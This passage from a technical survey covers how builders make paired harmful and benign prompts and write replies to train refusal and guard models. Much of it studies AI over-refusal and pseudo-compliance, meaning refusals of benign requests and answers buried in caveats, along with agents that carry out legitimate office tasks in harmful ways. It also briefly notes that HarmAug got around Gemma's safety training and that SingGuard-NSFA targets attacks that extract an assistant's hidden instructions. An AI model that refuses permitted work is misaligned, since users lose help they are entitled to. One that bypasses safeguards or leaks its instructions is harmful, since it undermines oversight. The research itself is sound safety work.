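Some of the published prompts still contain banned words, including one about "legal methods" for monitoring someone's online activities and another about "legitimate ways" to keep assets from being discovered. The worked examples are a likely cause, since three of the five printed ones contain banned words themselves ("illegal", "safety" and "legal"). Generators copy examples at least as readily as they follow rules, so a builder should check the examples for banned words first, and then the output.

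Cui and colleagues were building a test of over-refusal, so they asked for prompts that an overcautious model would refuse. They did not ask for rewrites that keep the seed's wording, and some are far from their seeds, such as a request about making a prop knife for a play, which was written from a seed about killing a person. Many are also easy for some models. Llama-3-70b refused only 2.2% of the 80,000 prompts, although the older Claude 2.1 refused 52.9%. Someone who wants pairs for training should add an instruction to keep the topic and key words, and could then select the closest acceptable rewrite from each set of five.

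### Mirroring by legitimate purpose

Rewriting leaves the generator to work out what would make a request acceptable. The alternative in *HaloGuard 1.0* is to decide this beforehand. Each harmful subcategory has a benign mirror with one of nine fixed angles:

- legal or statutory
- historical
- scientific
- statistical
- journalistic
- policy
- clinical or forensic
- detection or enforcement
- etymological

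For shoplifting, the statistical angle might lead to a question about how much shops lose each year, and the legal angle might lead to one about when concealing goods becomes theft. The shop owner's question belongs under the detection angle.

The generator takes the innocent use from the policy file's list of easily confused uses and the vocabulary from the file's list of shared words. For arson, the innocent uses include campfire skills and the forensic detection of accelerants, and the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point". Violence also has a set of figurative counterparts, such as "killer feature" in business talk. The files on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons need no such set, because people seldom use terms for these weapons as metaphors.

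Each mirror cites four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. The writer takes the position of a defender or scholar, and the mirror ends by stating that the content must not give operational detail. A check using search found and corrected errors in about 3% of the citations. The generation prompt also treats a criminal's request as harmful when it is merely reframed as fiction, history or the past tense, which covers the example of the car thief in the movie.

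The build program stops with an error if any harmful subcategory lacks a mirror, so coverage is complete at that level. Individual records are less strictly paired. The source pool has 155,769 benign twins, but only 231,231 records carry a partner's identifier, including some from pairs made in other ways. If every twin had its own partner and both stored the link, there would be at least 311,538 such records, so some twins must share a partner or some links must be missing from one or both records.

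Fixed angles are useful because a person can read the list and notice what is missing. The nine lean towards professional and scholarly purposes. They do not easily fit a customer who walked out with an unpaid item and wants to know what to do now, or a parent whose child has been caught stealing sweets. Real anchors also carry a risk, because a guard could learn to treat named statutes and agencies as signs that an instruction is benign. *HaloGuard 1.0* does not report results for a guard trained without the mirrors, so their separate contribution is unknown. A builder who adopts the method should probably add a few everyday angles, such as worry, curiosity and having been a victim.

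### Writing both halves in one call

A generator can also write the harmful instruction and its benign counterpart together. *HaloGuard 1.0* does this with a single generator per call, and *SingGuard-NSFA*, published in July 2026 by a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, does it with 74 open models. *SingGuard-NSFA* trains a guard to look for attacks on AI agents, which are systems that can run code and use tools. NSFA stands for "Not Secure For Agents". The policy covers risks such as stealing confidential data and misusing tools, but not violence, drugs or pornography. It divides these risks into 185 variants, 160 in user requests and 25 in agent replies.

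In the seed-free stage, each generator receives only the definition of a variant and writes several pairs. Each pair contains a risky item and a "hard negative", a benign item written to share the risky one's surface features. If the variant were theft of an assistant's hidden instructions, the risky item might be a request to reveal them and the benign item a question about how to write good ones. With 74 generators and 160 variants, there are up to 74 × 160 = 11,840 generation requests on the user side.

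The seed-based stage then takes one risky item from each combination of generator and variant as a seed. All 74 generators write new pairs for that variant from each seed, requiring up to 74 × 11,840 = 876,160 requests. The team keeps about 1,000 items per variant, drawn evenly from the generators so that no one model dominates. This order removes the need for a hand-written seed set and provides seeds for each variant from every model that could handle it.

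The seeds seem to have produced new text. After translation and filtering, the seed-free stage gives 484,862 user-side items and the seed-based stage gives 451,156. Removing duplicates between the two sets eliminates only 613 items, leaving 935,405. These figures overstate the variety, however, because the duplicate check compares only wording.

Because every generator writes both risky and benign items, its style should appear under both labels. Some pairs may be broken later, because the pipeline filters the risky and benign sets separately and can delete one half of a pair while keeping the other. This matters little for a guard that learns from single items. A builder who needs intact pairs, whether for testing or for keeping both halves on the same side of a data split, has to store the link between them and decide what to do with an item whose partner was deleted.

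### Searching for prompts that models wrongly refuse

All of these methods rely on guesses about which benign prompts will be difficult. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for benign prompts that a particular model refuses, using an evolutionary method that changes a prompt, keeps the variants that work best, combines them and repeats.

Each round has four steps.

1. GPT-4o writes variants of the current prompt. It may add a context that sounds harmful, a sensitive word or a strong emotion. The team derived these strategies from 500 prompts in earlier over-refusal tests. GPT-4o also has to explain why each variant is harmless, and as judge it then checks that explanation.
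2. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each safe variant several times, and a formula scores the variant on those answers.
3. GPT-4o combines parts of the highest-scoring variants into new prompts, which go through the same check and scoring.
4. The program chooses between the best new prompt and the current one as the start of the next round.

With K sampled replies y₁ to y_K, the score of a prompt x is

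F(x) = (1/K) Σₖ [ ln p(refusal | yₖ) + (λ/Tₖ) ln p(yₖ | x) ].

The first term comes from a small classifier that estimates whether reply yₖ is a refusal. The second is the target model's confidence in that reply, divided by the reply's length Tₖ so that long replies aren't penalized for their length. λ sets the weight of the confidence term. A high score means that the model refuses a harmless prompt with high confidence.

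A search that only ever moved upwards could get stuck on one mediocre trick. The program therefore accepts a new prompt x′ with probability

min(1, exp[(F(x′) − F(x))/τ]).

A prompt that scores higher than the current one always replaces it. A prompt that scores 0.5 lower replaces it 61% of the time when τ is 1, but less than 1% of the time when τ is 0.1. The program lowers τ from round to round, so it explores less as the search goes on.

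Wu and colleagues generated 582 benign test prompts from 800 harmful instructions in TRIDENT-CORE, the persona-based dataset. Nine models refused an average of 35% of these prompts. The team also ran two other methods on inputs from the same dataset, and the models refused an average of 14% of the prompts from Cui and colleagues' rewriting pipeline and 19% of those from a search method called PHTest. Part of the gap arises because Wu and colleagues' method targeted Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 65% of the new prompts. Without that model, the averages are 31% for the new prompts, 15% for the rewriting pipeline and 20% for PHTest. DeepSeek-V3, however, refused more of the PHTest prompts than of the new ones.

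However, the prompts are often poor counterparts to their seeds. One uses violent words to ask about baking, requesting a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour. F(x) doesn't reward staying close to the seed, so the search can leave the seed's topic as long as the model keeps refusing. Such prompts target a model's reaction to single words, but they don't teach it to distinguish a thief from a shop owner.

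They can still be useful in training. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TRIDENT-CORE together with benign prompts from different sources and measured refusals on XSTest. With TRIDENT-CORE alone, the refusal rate was 47%. Adding prompts from Cui and colleagues lowered it to 10%, PHTest prompts to 9% and EVOREFUSE prompts to 6%. Including such prompts made much more difference than the choice of method. For most builders, rewriting or mirroring is a sensible way to produce the bulk of the data, and a search is better for finding what the trained model still gets wrong. Builders would have to repeat the search after each round of training, because the model's weak points change.

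### One generator or two

The published pipelines divide the writing in different ways.

| Pipeline | Who writes the harmful side | Who writes the benign side | How the sides match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral 8x7B, in a later call | Five rewrites per seed |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | One generator | The same generator, in the same call | One to one |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | Each of 74 open models | The same model, in the same call | One to one when written |
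| Wu and colleagues | An existing dataset, TRIDENT-CORE | GPT-4o | From a seed, with no rule on closeness |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemma, a small Google model | An existing labelled dataset | None |

The method in the last row, *HarmAug*, divides the work most thoroughly. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a guard classifier small enough for a phone, but the available harmful instructions had too little variety. They had Gemma write 100,000 more, which required getting around the safety training that normally makes it decline such requests. A second model then wrote a refusal to each instruction, and a third, fine-tuned to comply, wrote a harmful reply. Llama Guard 3 labelled the resulting pairs, and also each instruction paired with an empty reply, so that the small guard could learn to judge prompts on their own.

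In this arrangement, the benign instructions come from the existing training set, WildGuardMix, and aren't matched to the new harmful ones. The extra data raised the small guard's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.727 to 0.736 over four benchmarks, though F1 fell slightly on one of them. Harmful-only data can evidently help a guard that has benign examples from elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't show whether matched counterparts would have helped more.

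To fully divide the generation of paired data between two models, one model would write the harmful instruction and another would rewrite it as a benign one. Wu and colleagues come closest to this, using GPT-4o to rewrite harmful instructions that a separate project produced.

When a single call has to produce both the harmful and the benign instruction, a refusal loses both. The labels stay balanced, but the dataset has fewer examples on that topic. With 74 generators, another model may accept the task, although some generators in *SingGuard-NSFA* still produced no valid risky item for some variants. Using a more permissive model for the harmful instruction only partly solves the problem, because the model that writes the benign one still has to read the harmful instruction and may refuse.

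Generating a finished pair in one call takes little compute, as does rewriting in batches. The 100,000 candidates of Cui and colleagues need roughly 1,000 requests for the seeds and 20,000 for the rewrites. A search takes far more compute per finished prompt because every round needs variants, safety checks and several replies from the target model.

How closely a benign instruction matches its harmful counterpart depends less on the number of models used than on what the model writing the benign instruction is given. A second model can match the harmful instruction as closely as the first could if it is given that instruction and told to keep the topic and wording. Benign prompts from an unrelated dataset match only by accident.

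A single generator has the clearer advantage in matching style. A builder who has to split the work between generators can pass both halves of each pair through one model for a final rewrite. That model may soften the harmful half, so someone has to check afterwards that the request is still harmful.

Comparing the published results can't settle the question, because the pipelines also differ in seeds, filters and purpose. The sensible default is still to use one generator, and to add a second for topics the first declines or handles badly.

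### Why close counterparts need ordinary company

A dataset made entirely of pairs covers only sensitive topics. A model could handle every pair correctly and still behave strangely on an ordinary question, such as how to boil an egg, because no pair resembles it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a safe prompt that the guard blocks because it is close to a particular harm, such as the shop owner's question. A baseline false positive is an everyday prompt that the guard blocks even though it is not close to any harm, perhaps because of an aggressive tone or odd formatting. For example, an early version of the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, an error that more benign counterparts about theft or weapons would not have fixed.

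A guard can wrongly block more ordinary prompts than benign prompts near a boundary, even if it rarely makes mistakes on ordinary ones. Suppose 10,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones, 200 benign ones near a boundary and 9,700 ordinary ones. A guard that wrongly blocks 20% of the boundary prompts and 1% of the ordinary ones will block 40 boundary prompts and 97 ordinary ones.

The harmless data in *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore has two tiers. The first comes from the permitted part of each harmful-topic file and includes the mirrors. The second, called shared-harmless, comes from the 17 files on ordinary subjects.

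| Type of record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Shared-harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The pipeline steers the shared tier towards phrases that resemble harmful ones, so the tier is less ordinary than its name suggests. One of its categories consists of innocent role-play and claims of authority that look like attempts to trick a model. The tier makes up only 7.9% of the English records, compared with the builders' target of 30% for an English-only release.

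López-Ávila and colleagues use a similar combination for refusal training. Besides the harmful set and the boundary pairs, they generate a benign complement covering the harmless parts of the same subject. For political manipulation, that would include ordinary questions about elections.

*SingGuard-NSFA* sets its proportions by rule. For each broad area of risk it trains a small classifier with at most three negatives for every risky item. Hard negatives come first, up to the number of risky items. The program then splits the remaining room evenly between items that are risky in some other way and general benign ones. For malicious code there are 147,935 risky items and 46,562 hard negatives, which leaves

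3 × 147,935 − 46,562 = 397,243

places, or about 198,621 for each of the other two groups. The general benign group fills its share, and the other group runs out at 162,414.

Hard negatives make up 11% of the negatives for malicious code in *SingGuard-NSFA*, whereas boundary prompts make up 74% of the harmless records in *HaloGuard 1.0*. The two figures are not quite comparable, because every benign item in *SingGuard-NSFA* was first written as the counterpart of a risky one. Its "general benign" items are mostly counterparts to other risks, so everyday requests may be scarce. Neither project tests how the mix affects the results. A builder therefore has to choose a starting ratio, measure boundary and baseline errors separately on held-out prompts, and add more of the kind of data that addresses the larger error.

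### When an innocent request leads to harm

Everything so far assumes that the prompt alone determines whether a model should refuse or answer. That assumption is weaker when the model acts as an agent. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a test that Scale AI released in October, contains 110 office tasks in which the request is legitimate but carrying it out carelessly does harm.

In one example, a manager asks an agent to book a room for 45 minutes with an employee and a colleague. The manager explains that the employee has missed a target for three months and will go on a formal improvement plan. Booking the meeting is fine, but the whole company can see the calendar, so putting the reason in the title would reveal the employee's poor performance to everyone.

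The tasks take place in nine simulated workplaces, each with hundreds of emails, documents and calendar entries. The limit that the agent has to respect is sometimes written in a record, sometimes has to be inferred from several records, and sometimes is simply a matter of tact. In 91 of the tasks, the request itself doesn't conflict with any limit, and the only danger is in how the agent carries it out. In the other 19, doing exactly as asked would violate a limit that the user has overlooked.

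Li and colleagues ran four agents five times on each task. An agent passed an attempt if it did the job safely or stopped to ask the user first.

| Model | Tasks safe on all five attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.1% |

DeepSeek V4-Pro made at least one safe attempt on 51.8% of the tasks, so it could act safely on many of them but did not do so reliably. These rates overstate how often agents act unsafely in ordinary office work, because the team wrote the original tasks to be difficult. They kept those on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted unsafely in two runs out of three, and then had models generate more like them.

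The contrast in this pair has to come from the surroundings rather than the wording of the manager's request. The request is already benign, so refusing it would be over-refusal, but an agent that simply complies may still do damage. A builder could keep the request word for word and change who can read the calendar, from the whole company to only the three participants. Writing the reason in the title would be harmful in the first case and harmless in the second, and the agent would have to check who can read the calendar to know which case it was in.

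## Writing the replies to both kinds of instruction

In refusal training, the model copies the replies in the dataset, including how the refusals begin, whether they give a reason, and how fully the benign replies answer the instructions. Who or what writes the replies therefore affects much more than whether the model refuses.

### What each reply should contain

The reply to a harmful instruction has to withhold the harmful help. For the request for tips on getting away with shoplifting, a suitable reply would be:

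> I won't give tips for avoiding notice because they would help someone take goods without paying. If money is short, a food bank or a local advice service may help. If you've already taken something, a solicitor can explain what might happen next.

The benign instruction needs a full answer. The shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for could get this one:

> Common shoplifting methods are hiding goods in a coat, bag or pushchair, swapping price labels, and working in pairs so that one person distracts the staff. Some thieves also return stolen goods for a refund. It helps to greet customers as they come in, keep expensive items in view of the till and ask for a receipt with every return.

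This answer includes no request for proof that the user owns a shop and no warning against stealing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, use the term pseudo-compliance for replies that look like answers but partly refuse, deflect or dwell on ethical caveats. When one of their models was asked how to blow up a balloon, its reply began with an apology for being unable to explain anything that might cause harm, and only then discussed balloons. Using such replies as benign targets in the dataset will train the model to produce more of them.

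Some requests call for a safe partial answer. A person who asks how the security tags on clothes work may be curious, run a shop or plan to steal. A partial answer can explain that the tag sets off a sensor at the exit without saying how to remove it. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) makes this the general aim of training, using a reward that penalises unsafe content by severity and credits indirect help. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, the method improved safety on requests with both good and bad uses, and the remaining failures were less severe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

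A builder who wants partial answers has to state in the policy which details to leave out. Otherwise the reply writer and the judge will each use their own standard.

### When a guard needs replies

A guard that checks the assistant's output needs both safe and unsafe replies to harmful prompts, unlike a guard that reads only prompts. Builders often get the safe replies from a safety-trained model, which tends to refuse, and the unsafe ones from a model without safety training.

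Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, are labelled "unharmful". In another set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard model can learn from such data that an apology makes a reply safe, even though a reply can apologise and then help with the harmful request.

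Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 additional safe replies, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject. Two guards trained on Aegis2 data relied much less on refusal phrases than the other guards did, though their base models also differ. A builder can also add the missing combination, which is replies labeled "unsafe" that open with a refusal but then give harmful help.

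### An outside model or the model itself

The easiest option is to have a stronger outside model write the replies. For TRIDENT-CORE, Wu and colleagues used a template to instruct GPT-4o-mini to identify what was harmful in the request, cite a relevant legal or ethical principle, keep a considerate tone and suggest something constructive. An outside model can write good refusals even if the model being trained can't, but the trained model also learns the outside model's vocabulary and style.

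Alternatively, the model being trained can write its own replies. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *ThinkSafe* with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because these models often complied with harmful prompts, the team added an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse. They then used Llama Guard 3 to remove unsafe replies. They left the added instruction out of the training examples so that the model learned to refuse without it. The model answered benign prompts without an added instruction.

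The case for this method is that it changes the model less. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to some prompt, and let α be the total probability of the replies that pass the safety filter. Among those replies, the model's own distribution is p⁺(y) = p(y)/α. For any source r whose replies all pass the filter,

KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The term −ln α is the same for every source, so the model's own accepted replies require the least change. The added instruction distorts them somewhat, because it alters which refusals the model prefers. But without it, the model may produce hardly any refusals to collect. If a model refuses a prompt one time in 50, a builder needs 50 attempts on average to get one usable reply.

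A small divergence doesn't guarantee a better model, so Lee and colleagues also compared trained models. DirectRefusal trains on short template refusals, SafeChain on replies from a stronger model, and STAR-1 on 1,000 selected replies from a larger model. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training replies | Harmful replies, mean of three tests | XSTest over-refusal | Mean score on four reasoning tests |
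|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Template refusals (DirectRefusal) | 26.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| Outside model (SafeChain) | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.9% |
| Outside model (STAR-1) | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| The model itself (ThinkSafe) | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

The comparison between SafeChain and ThinkSafe is the fairest because both use the same prompts. Training the model on its own replies made it much safer, while training it on SafeChain's replies left it slightly less safe than before and worse at reasoning.

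### Prompts without an accepted refusal

López-Ávila and colleagues adapted the ThinkSafe recipe for their work on political persuasion. They used WildGuard, an open guard model that also recognises refusals, to check the refusals that Qwen3-8B wrote. They trained on the harmful prompts with the ordinary imitation loss, and on the benign prompts with a different loss that kept the model's word probabilities close to those of the original model. They trained for up to 12 passes through the data and saved the model after each pass.

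After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of the harmful prompts (19.88%) had no refusal that WildGuard accepted. A simple pipeline would drop these prompts without any record. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because in most of these cases the model complied despite an instruction to refuse. They are therefore probably the prompts on which it most needs training.

Suppose 80 of every 100 prompts are blunt and 20 are subtle, and one attempt produces an accepted refusal for 95% of the blunt ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The pipeline keeps 76 blunt prompts and 4 subtle ones. It loses a fifth of the data, much as in the real case, but the subtle share falls from 20% to 5%. A test set filtered the same way would also contain few subtle prompts, so it would hide the damage.

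López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs. Escalate retries the failed prompts in up to four stages, with a stronger instruction in the later ones, and it left only 79 prompts, or 0.20%, without a refusal. Graft gives each failed prompt a general refusal that the model wrote for some other prompt. Graft takes little compute, but it works only for refusals, because a helpful answer has to fit its own question. It also attaches impersonal refusals to the prompts that were hardest for the model to recognise. The team doesn't claim that either repair produces the better model. Retrying seems the better default because each reply then responds to its own prompt, and a person can write the few replies that are still missing.

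### Outside answers to benign prompts

The same project also compared sources of replies to benign prompts. The team trained one model on SafeChain's replies to about 5,000 of its benign prompts and another on Qwen3-8B's own replies, which WildGuard had confirmed were not refusals. After four training passes, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.20% (38 of 250 safe prompts) with SafeChain's replies and 5.20% (13 of 250) with the model's own. When training also included the grafted refusals to harmful prompts, over-refusal fell from 25.20% to 4.40%. Harmful replies on broader safety tests became slightly more common.

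Because the source of the replies and the WildGuard check changed together, either could explain the improvement. A related comparison suggests it was the source, since adding the check brought no significant further gain when Qwen3-8B had already written the replies to a set of benign counterparts. The improvement could also be due to chance, since two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds differed by as much as 8 percentage points on XSTest. The drop of 10 points is only slightly larger than that, but the drop of nearly 21 points with grafted refusals is harder to attribute to chance.

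It makes sense for most builders to try the model's own replies to both harmful and benign instructions first, then use an outside model where those replies are poor. A model without knowledge of why something is dangerous can't explain the danger, however firm the added instruction to refuse.

### Harmful replies as negative examples

A dataset can also contain replies for the model to avoid. In PT-ALIGN, the method of Xu and colleagues, the model being trained writes a safe reply and a toxic reply to each instruction. Training then makes the safe reply more likely and the toxic one less likely.

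The likelihood loss handles the safe reply:

L_MLE = −(1/N) Σₜ ln Pr_θ(pₜ | p₁…pₜ₋₁, i).

Here i is the instruction, p is the safe reply, and pₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of that reply. Pr_θ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns to that token given the instruction and the earlier tokens. Dividing by N turns the total into an average.

The unlikelihood loss handles the toxic reply n, whose t-th token is nₜ:

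L_UT = −(1/N) Σₜ ln(1 − Pr_θ(nₜ | n₁…nₜ₋₁, i)).

A toxic token with probability 0.9 adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to this sum, while one with probability 0.1 adds only about 0.1. The sum starts at the first position where the toxic reply differs from the safe one. If both began "Shoplifting is", penalising those words in the toxic reply would also make the safe reply less likely. The total loss is

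L = L_MLE + λL_UT,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Of the four values the team tried, from 0.1 to 1, 0.4 worked best.

The main experiment used LLaMA2-13B before any safety training. In the multiple-choice tests, a model answers a question correctly if it assigns a higher probability to the better of two replies.

| Version | Harm score (lower is better) | Harmlessness questions | Helpfulness questions |
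|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.21 | 74.14% | 81.36% |
| Safe replies only | 0.43 | 98.28% | 76.27% |
| Safe and toxic replies | 0.30 | 98.28% | 81.36% |

The safe replies account for most of the gain in safety. The toxic ones seem to restore helpfulness, but the difference is only three of the 59 helpfulness questions. When the penalty covered the shared openings too, helpfulness fell to 77.97%. The full method also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 29.37% to 0.51%. Xu and colleagues report no over-refusal test, and choosing between two given replies doesn't show whether a model would refuse the shop owner.

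### Whether refusals cause over-refusal

In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) combined 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers with up to 1,000 toxic prompts and harmful replies. They generated the replies to the toxic prompts with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, and used OpenAI's moderation service to select the harmful ones. They included no safe replies to toxic prompts, so the experiment could test whether over-refusal appears even without refusals in the data.

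Their loss builds on the earth mover's distance (EMD), the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another:

EMD(P, Q) = min over γ of Σ γ(x, y)[1 − cos(eₓ, e_y)].

P is the distribution of the next token in the harmful reply, and Q is the model's prediction. γ(x, y) is the amount of probability that moves from token x to token y, and its totals must match P and Q. Each move is weighted according to the tokens' embeddings eₓ and e_y, and the weight is small when the words have similar meanings.

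The model is trained to increase this distance. An unlikelihood loss falls when the model replaces "steal" with "rob", but the EMD barely changes because the two words are close in meaning. Computing the exact distance for every token would be slow, so training uses a lower bound. Increasing this bound pushes the embedding of the harmful token away from the probability-weighted average embedding of the model's predictions. Ordinary answers are still trained with the usual imitation loss.

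The method needed little safety data. With 100 toxic prompts, Llama 7B gave harmful replies to 5 of 518 test prompts, compared with 80 after training on safe replies, the approach used by Bianchi and colleagues. With 1,000 toxic prompts, the counts were 0 and 14.

But over-refusal on XSTest still rose as the models became safer. The EMD loss, an unlikelihood loss and training on safe replies all gave roughly the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusals in the training data are not the cause of over-refusal.

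The experiment shows that over-refusal can arise without refusals in the training data. It doesn't show that including refusals is harmless, because all three methods also lack benign counterparts to the harmful instructions, so a model can satisfy any of them by avoiding the whole topic.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) comes closer to attributing over-refusal to the refusals used in training. It reports that training on toxic prompts with safe refusals raised the rejection rate for prompts that only looked toxic to above 20%. But it compares models before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of the refusals from that of the prompts either.

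Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, kept the harmful prompts and refusals the same and changed the benign data. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest, so a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. After training on refusals alone, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused all of these harmless prompts, up from 3.63% before.

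They then retrained the model with benign examples included. It refused 99.85% of the hard benign prompts in OR-Bench when trained with about 22,000 ordinary examples, but 59.21% when trained with 248 examples based on the harmless versions. With the 248 examples, though, attacks in one safety test succeeded 7.95% of the time instead of 1.36%. Counting refusals by stock phrases makes the exact rates uncertain, but the difference is large. Much of the over-refusal evidently came from the lack of matching benign prompts.

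Lu and colleagues had less success with similar data. They added 3,335 harmless prompts containing words from the toxic ones, with answers from Mixtral. The model became less safe, and under a stronger penalty it sometimes answered in a language other than English. They suspect the machine-generated data was the cause, but Xue and colleagues also used machine-written prompts, and their models stayed mostly safe. Perhaps the model became less safe because the penalty discouraged certain replies to toxic prompts without giving it a reply to imitate.

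### Stock openings and reasoned refusals

Kim and Kim ran the most direct test of the replies themselves. They took 256 harmful prompts from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues and had a model rewrite only the refusals. They then trained several base models on each version together with 1,024 ordinary examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reply to harmful prompts in training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
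|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then a reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, with the refusal at the end | 60% | 4% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 6% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

The wording of the refusals therefore affects over-refusal even when the prompts stay the same, and here it did so with little change in safety. On four tests with adversarial prompts, the average rate of harmful replies was 20% for the version with reasons alone and 21% for the one with stock refusals and reasons. This doesn't fit the single curve that Lu and colleagues found. Both the lack of benign prompts and the form of the refusals seem to contribute to over-refusal.

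"Thank you for asking!" refuses nothing, yet it did nearly as much damage as an apology, which suggests how this happens. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If every harmful prompt has a reply with the same opening, the model can predict that opening from a suspicious word in the prompt. Once it has written the opening, it continues with a refusal, because that is what followed the opening in training. When the reply begins with a reason that fits the request, the model has to use the meaning of the request to predict even the first few words.

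Kim and Kim also tied the stock refusal to single words. In one version, only the replies to prompts containing "steal", about 51 of the 256, began with it. The trained model answered 52% of 50 benign prompts containing "steal", down from 64% when replies gave only reasons. The rate also fell for "drug", "kill", "money" and "shoot" when each was the chosen word. The effect extended beyond the chosen word, with answers to benign prompts about money falling from 60% to 42% when the stock refusal was tied to one of the other words.

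If a reply leaves out the explicit refusal, a user may not realise that the model has declined. A compromise is to name the problem first and then decline, as the sample reply to the would-be shoplifter does. The reasons also have to differ from one request to the next. A template like the one for TRIDENT-CORE ensures that each reply contains a reason, but if thousands of replies follow the same plan, a stock structure could replace the stock opening. To stop the model from giving the same refusal every time, Xu and colleagues had it write out its thoughts about each instruction before the safe reply, then removed those thoughts from the training data.

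## How the label leaks into the data

Label leakage can cause a model to learn the wrong rule even when every label in the dataset is correct. If most harmful instructions open with the same word, or all come from one generator, the model can predict the label from that feature instead of from what the user is asking for. Split leakage is a separate fault, in which related items end up on both sides of the train-test split.

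Leaked cues and overlap between the training and test data need separate fixes. A leaked cue is usually as common in the test data as in the training data, so a model that relies on it scores well even after a careful split. A dataset with no leaked cues can still give an inflated score if the test data contains translations or rewordings of training items.

### Measuring a leak

Let Y be the label, harmful or benign, and let S be a surface cue, such as whether an instruction opens with the word "Provide". Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y:

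I(S;Y) = Σ p(s,y) log₂ [ p(s,y) / (p(s) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of cue and label. The unit is the bit. The value is zero when the cue is equally common under both labels. In a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, it reaches 1 bit when the cue always gives the label away.

Suppose 60% of the harmful instructions and 5% of the benign ones open with "Provide", and the two sides are the same size. A program that calls every such instruction harmful and everything else benign gets 60% of the harmful side and 95% of the benign side right, for an accuracy of 77.5%. "Provide" opens 32.5% of all the instructions. Writing h(q) for the uncertainty −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q), the mutual information is

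I(S;Y) = h(0.325) − ½[h(0.60) + h(0.05)] ≈ 0.910 − 0.629 ≈ 0.28 bits.

The word is unrelated to harm, but an instruction in this dataset that opens with it has a 92% chance of being harmful.

Good pairing removes such a cue. If the two instructions in each pair either both open with "Provide" or both don't, that opening is equally common under both labels and I(S;Y) is zero.

A low value for one cue doesn't show that the data is clean. A phrase that appears in 2% of the harmful items and no benign ones carries only 0.01 bits because it is rare, but a model can treat it as a certain sign of harm. Weak cues also add up. If 25 independent cues each appear in 60% of harmful items and 40% of benign ones, any one of them gives 60% accuracy, but a majority vote gives about 85%.

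Cues that are uninformative on their own can reveal the label in combination. For example, half the harmful items and half the benign items might be long, and half of each might contain a list. If the harmful lists are all in long items and the benign lists are all in short ones, length and format together reveal every label. Dataset builders therefore can't rely on checking for suspect words and have to train simple classifiers on the data as well.

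### Where the cues come from

Most leaks come from some step in the pipeline that treats the harmful and benign sides differently.

| Source | How it could mark the label in a dataset on theft |
|---|---|
| Different generators | One model writes the thieves' requests and another writes the shopkeepers' |
| Different prompt templates | One template asks for commands and the other for questions |
| Length | Benign requests explain their purpose and run longer |
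| Giveaway words | Only the benign requests contain "legal" or "prevent" |
| Language | Only the harmful requests have Chinese versions |
| Formatting | Only the harmful requests come inside a story or a code block |
| One-sided filters | A translator declines the harmful half and translates the benign half |

#### How easily a generator gives itself away

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how recognisable a model's writing is. They gave the same prompts to five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 11,000 replies from each. A classifier trained on most of these replies identified the source of the remaining ones with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two models to choose between, accuracy was at least 97.2% for every pair.

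Much of the signal is in the choice of words. After the team removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy was still 88.9%. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5%, and the first token of a reply alone gave about 50% accuracy.

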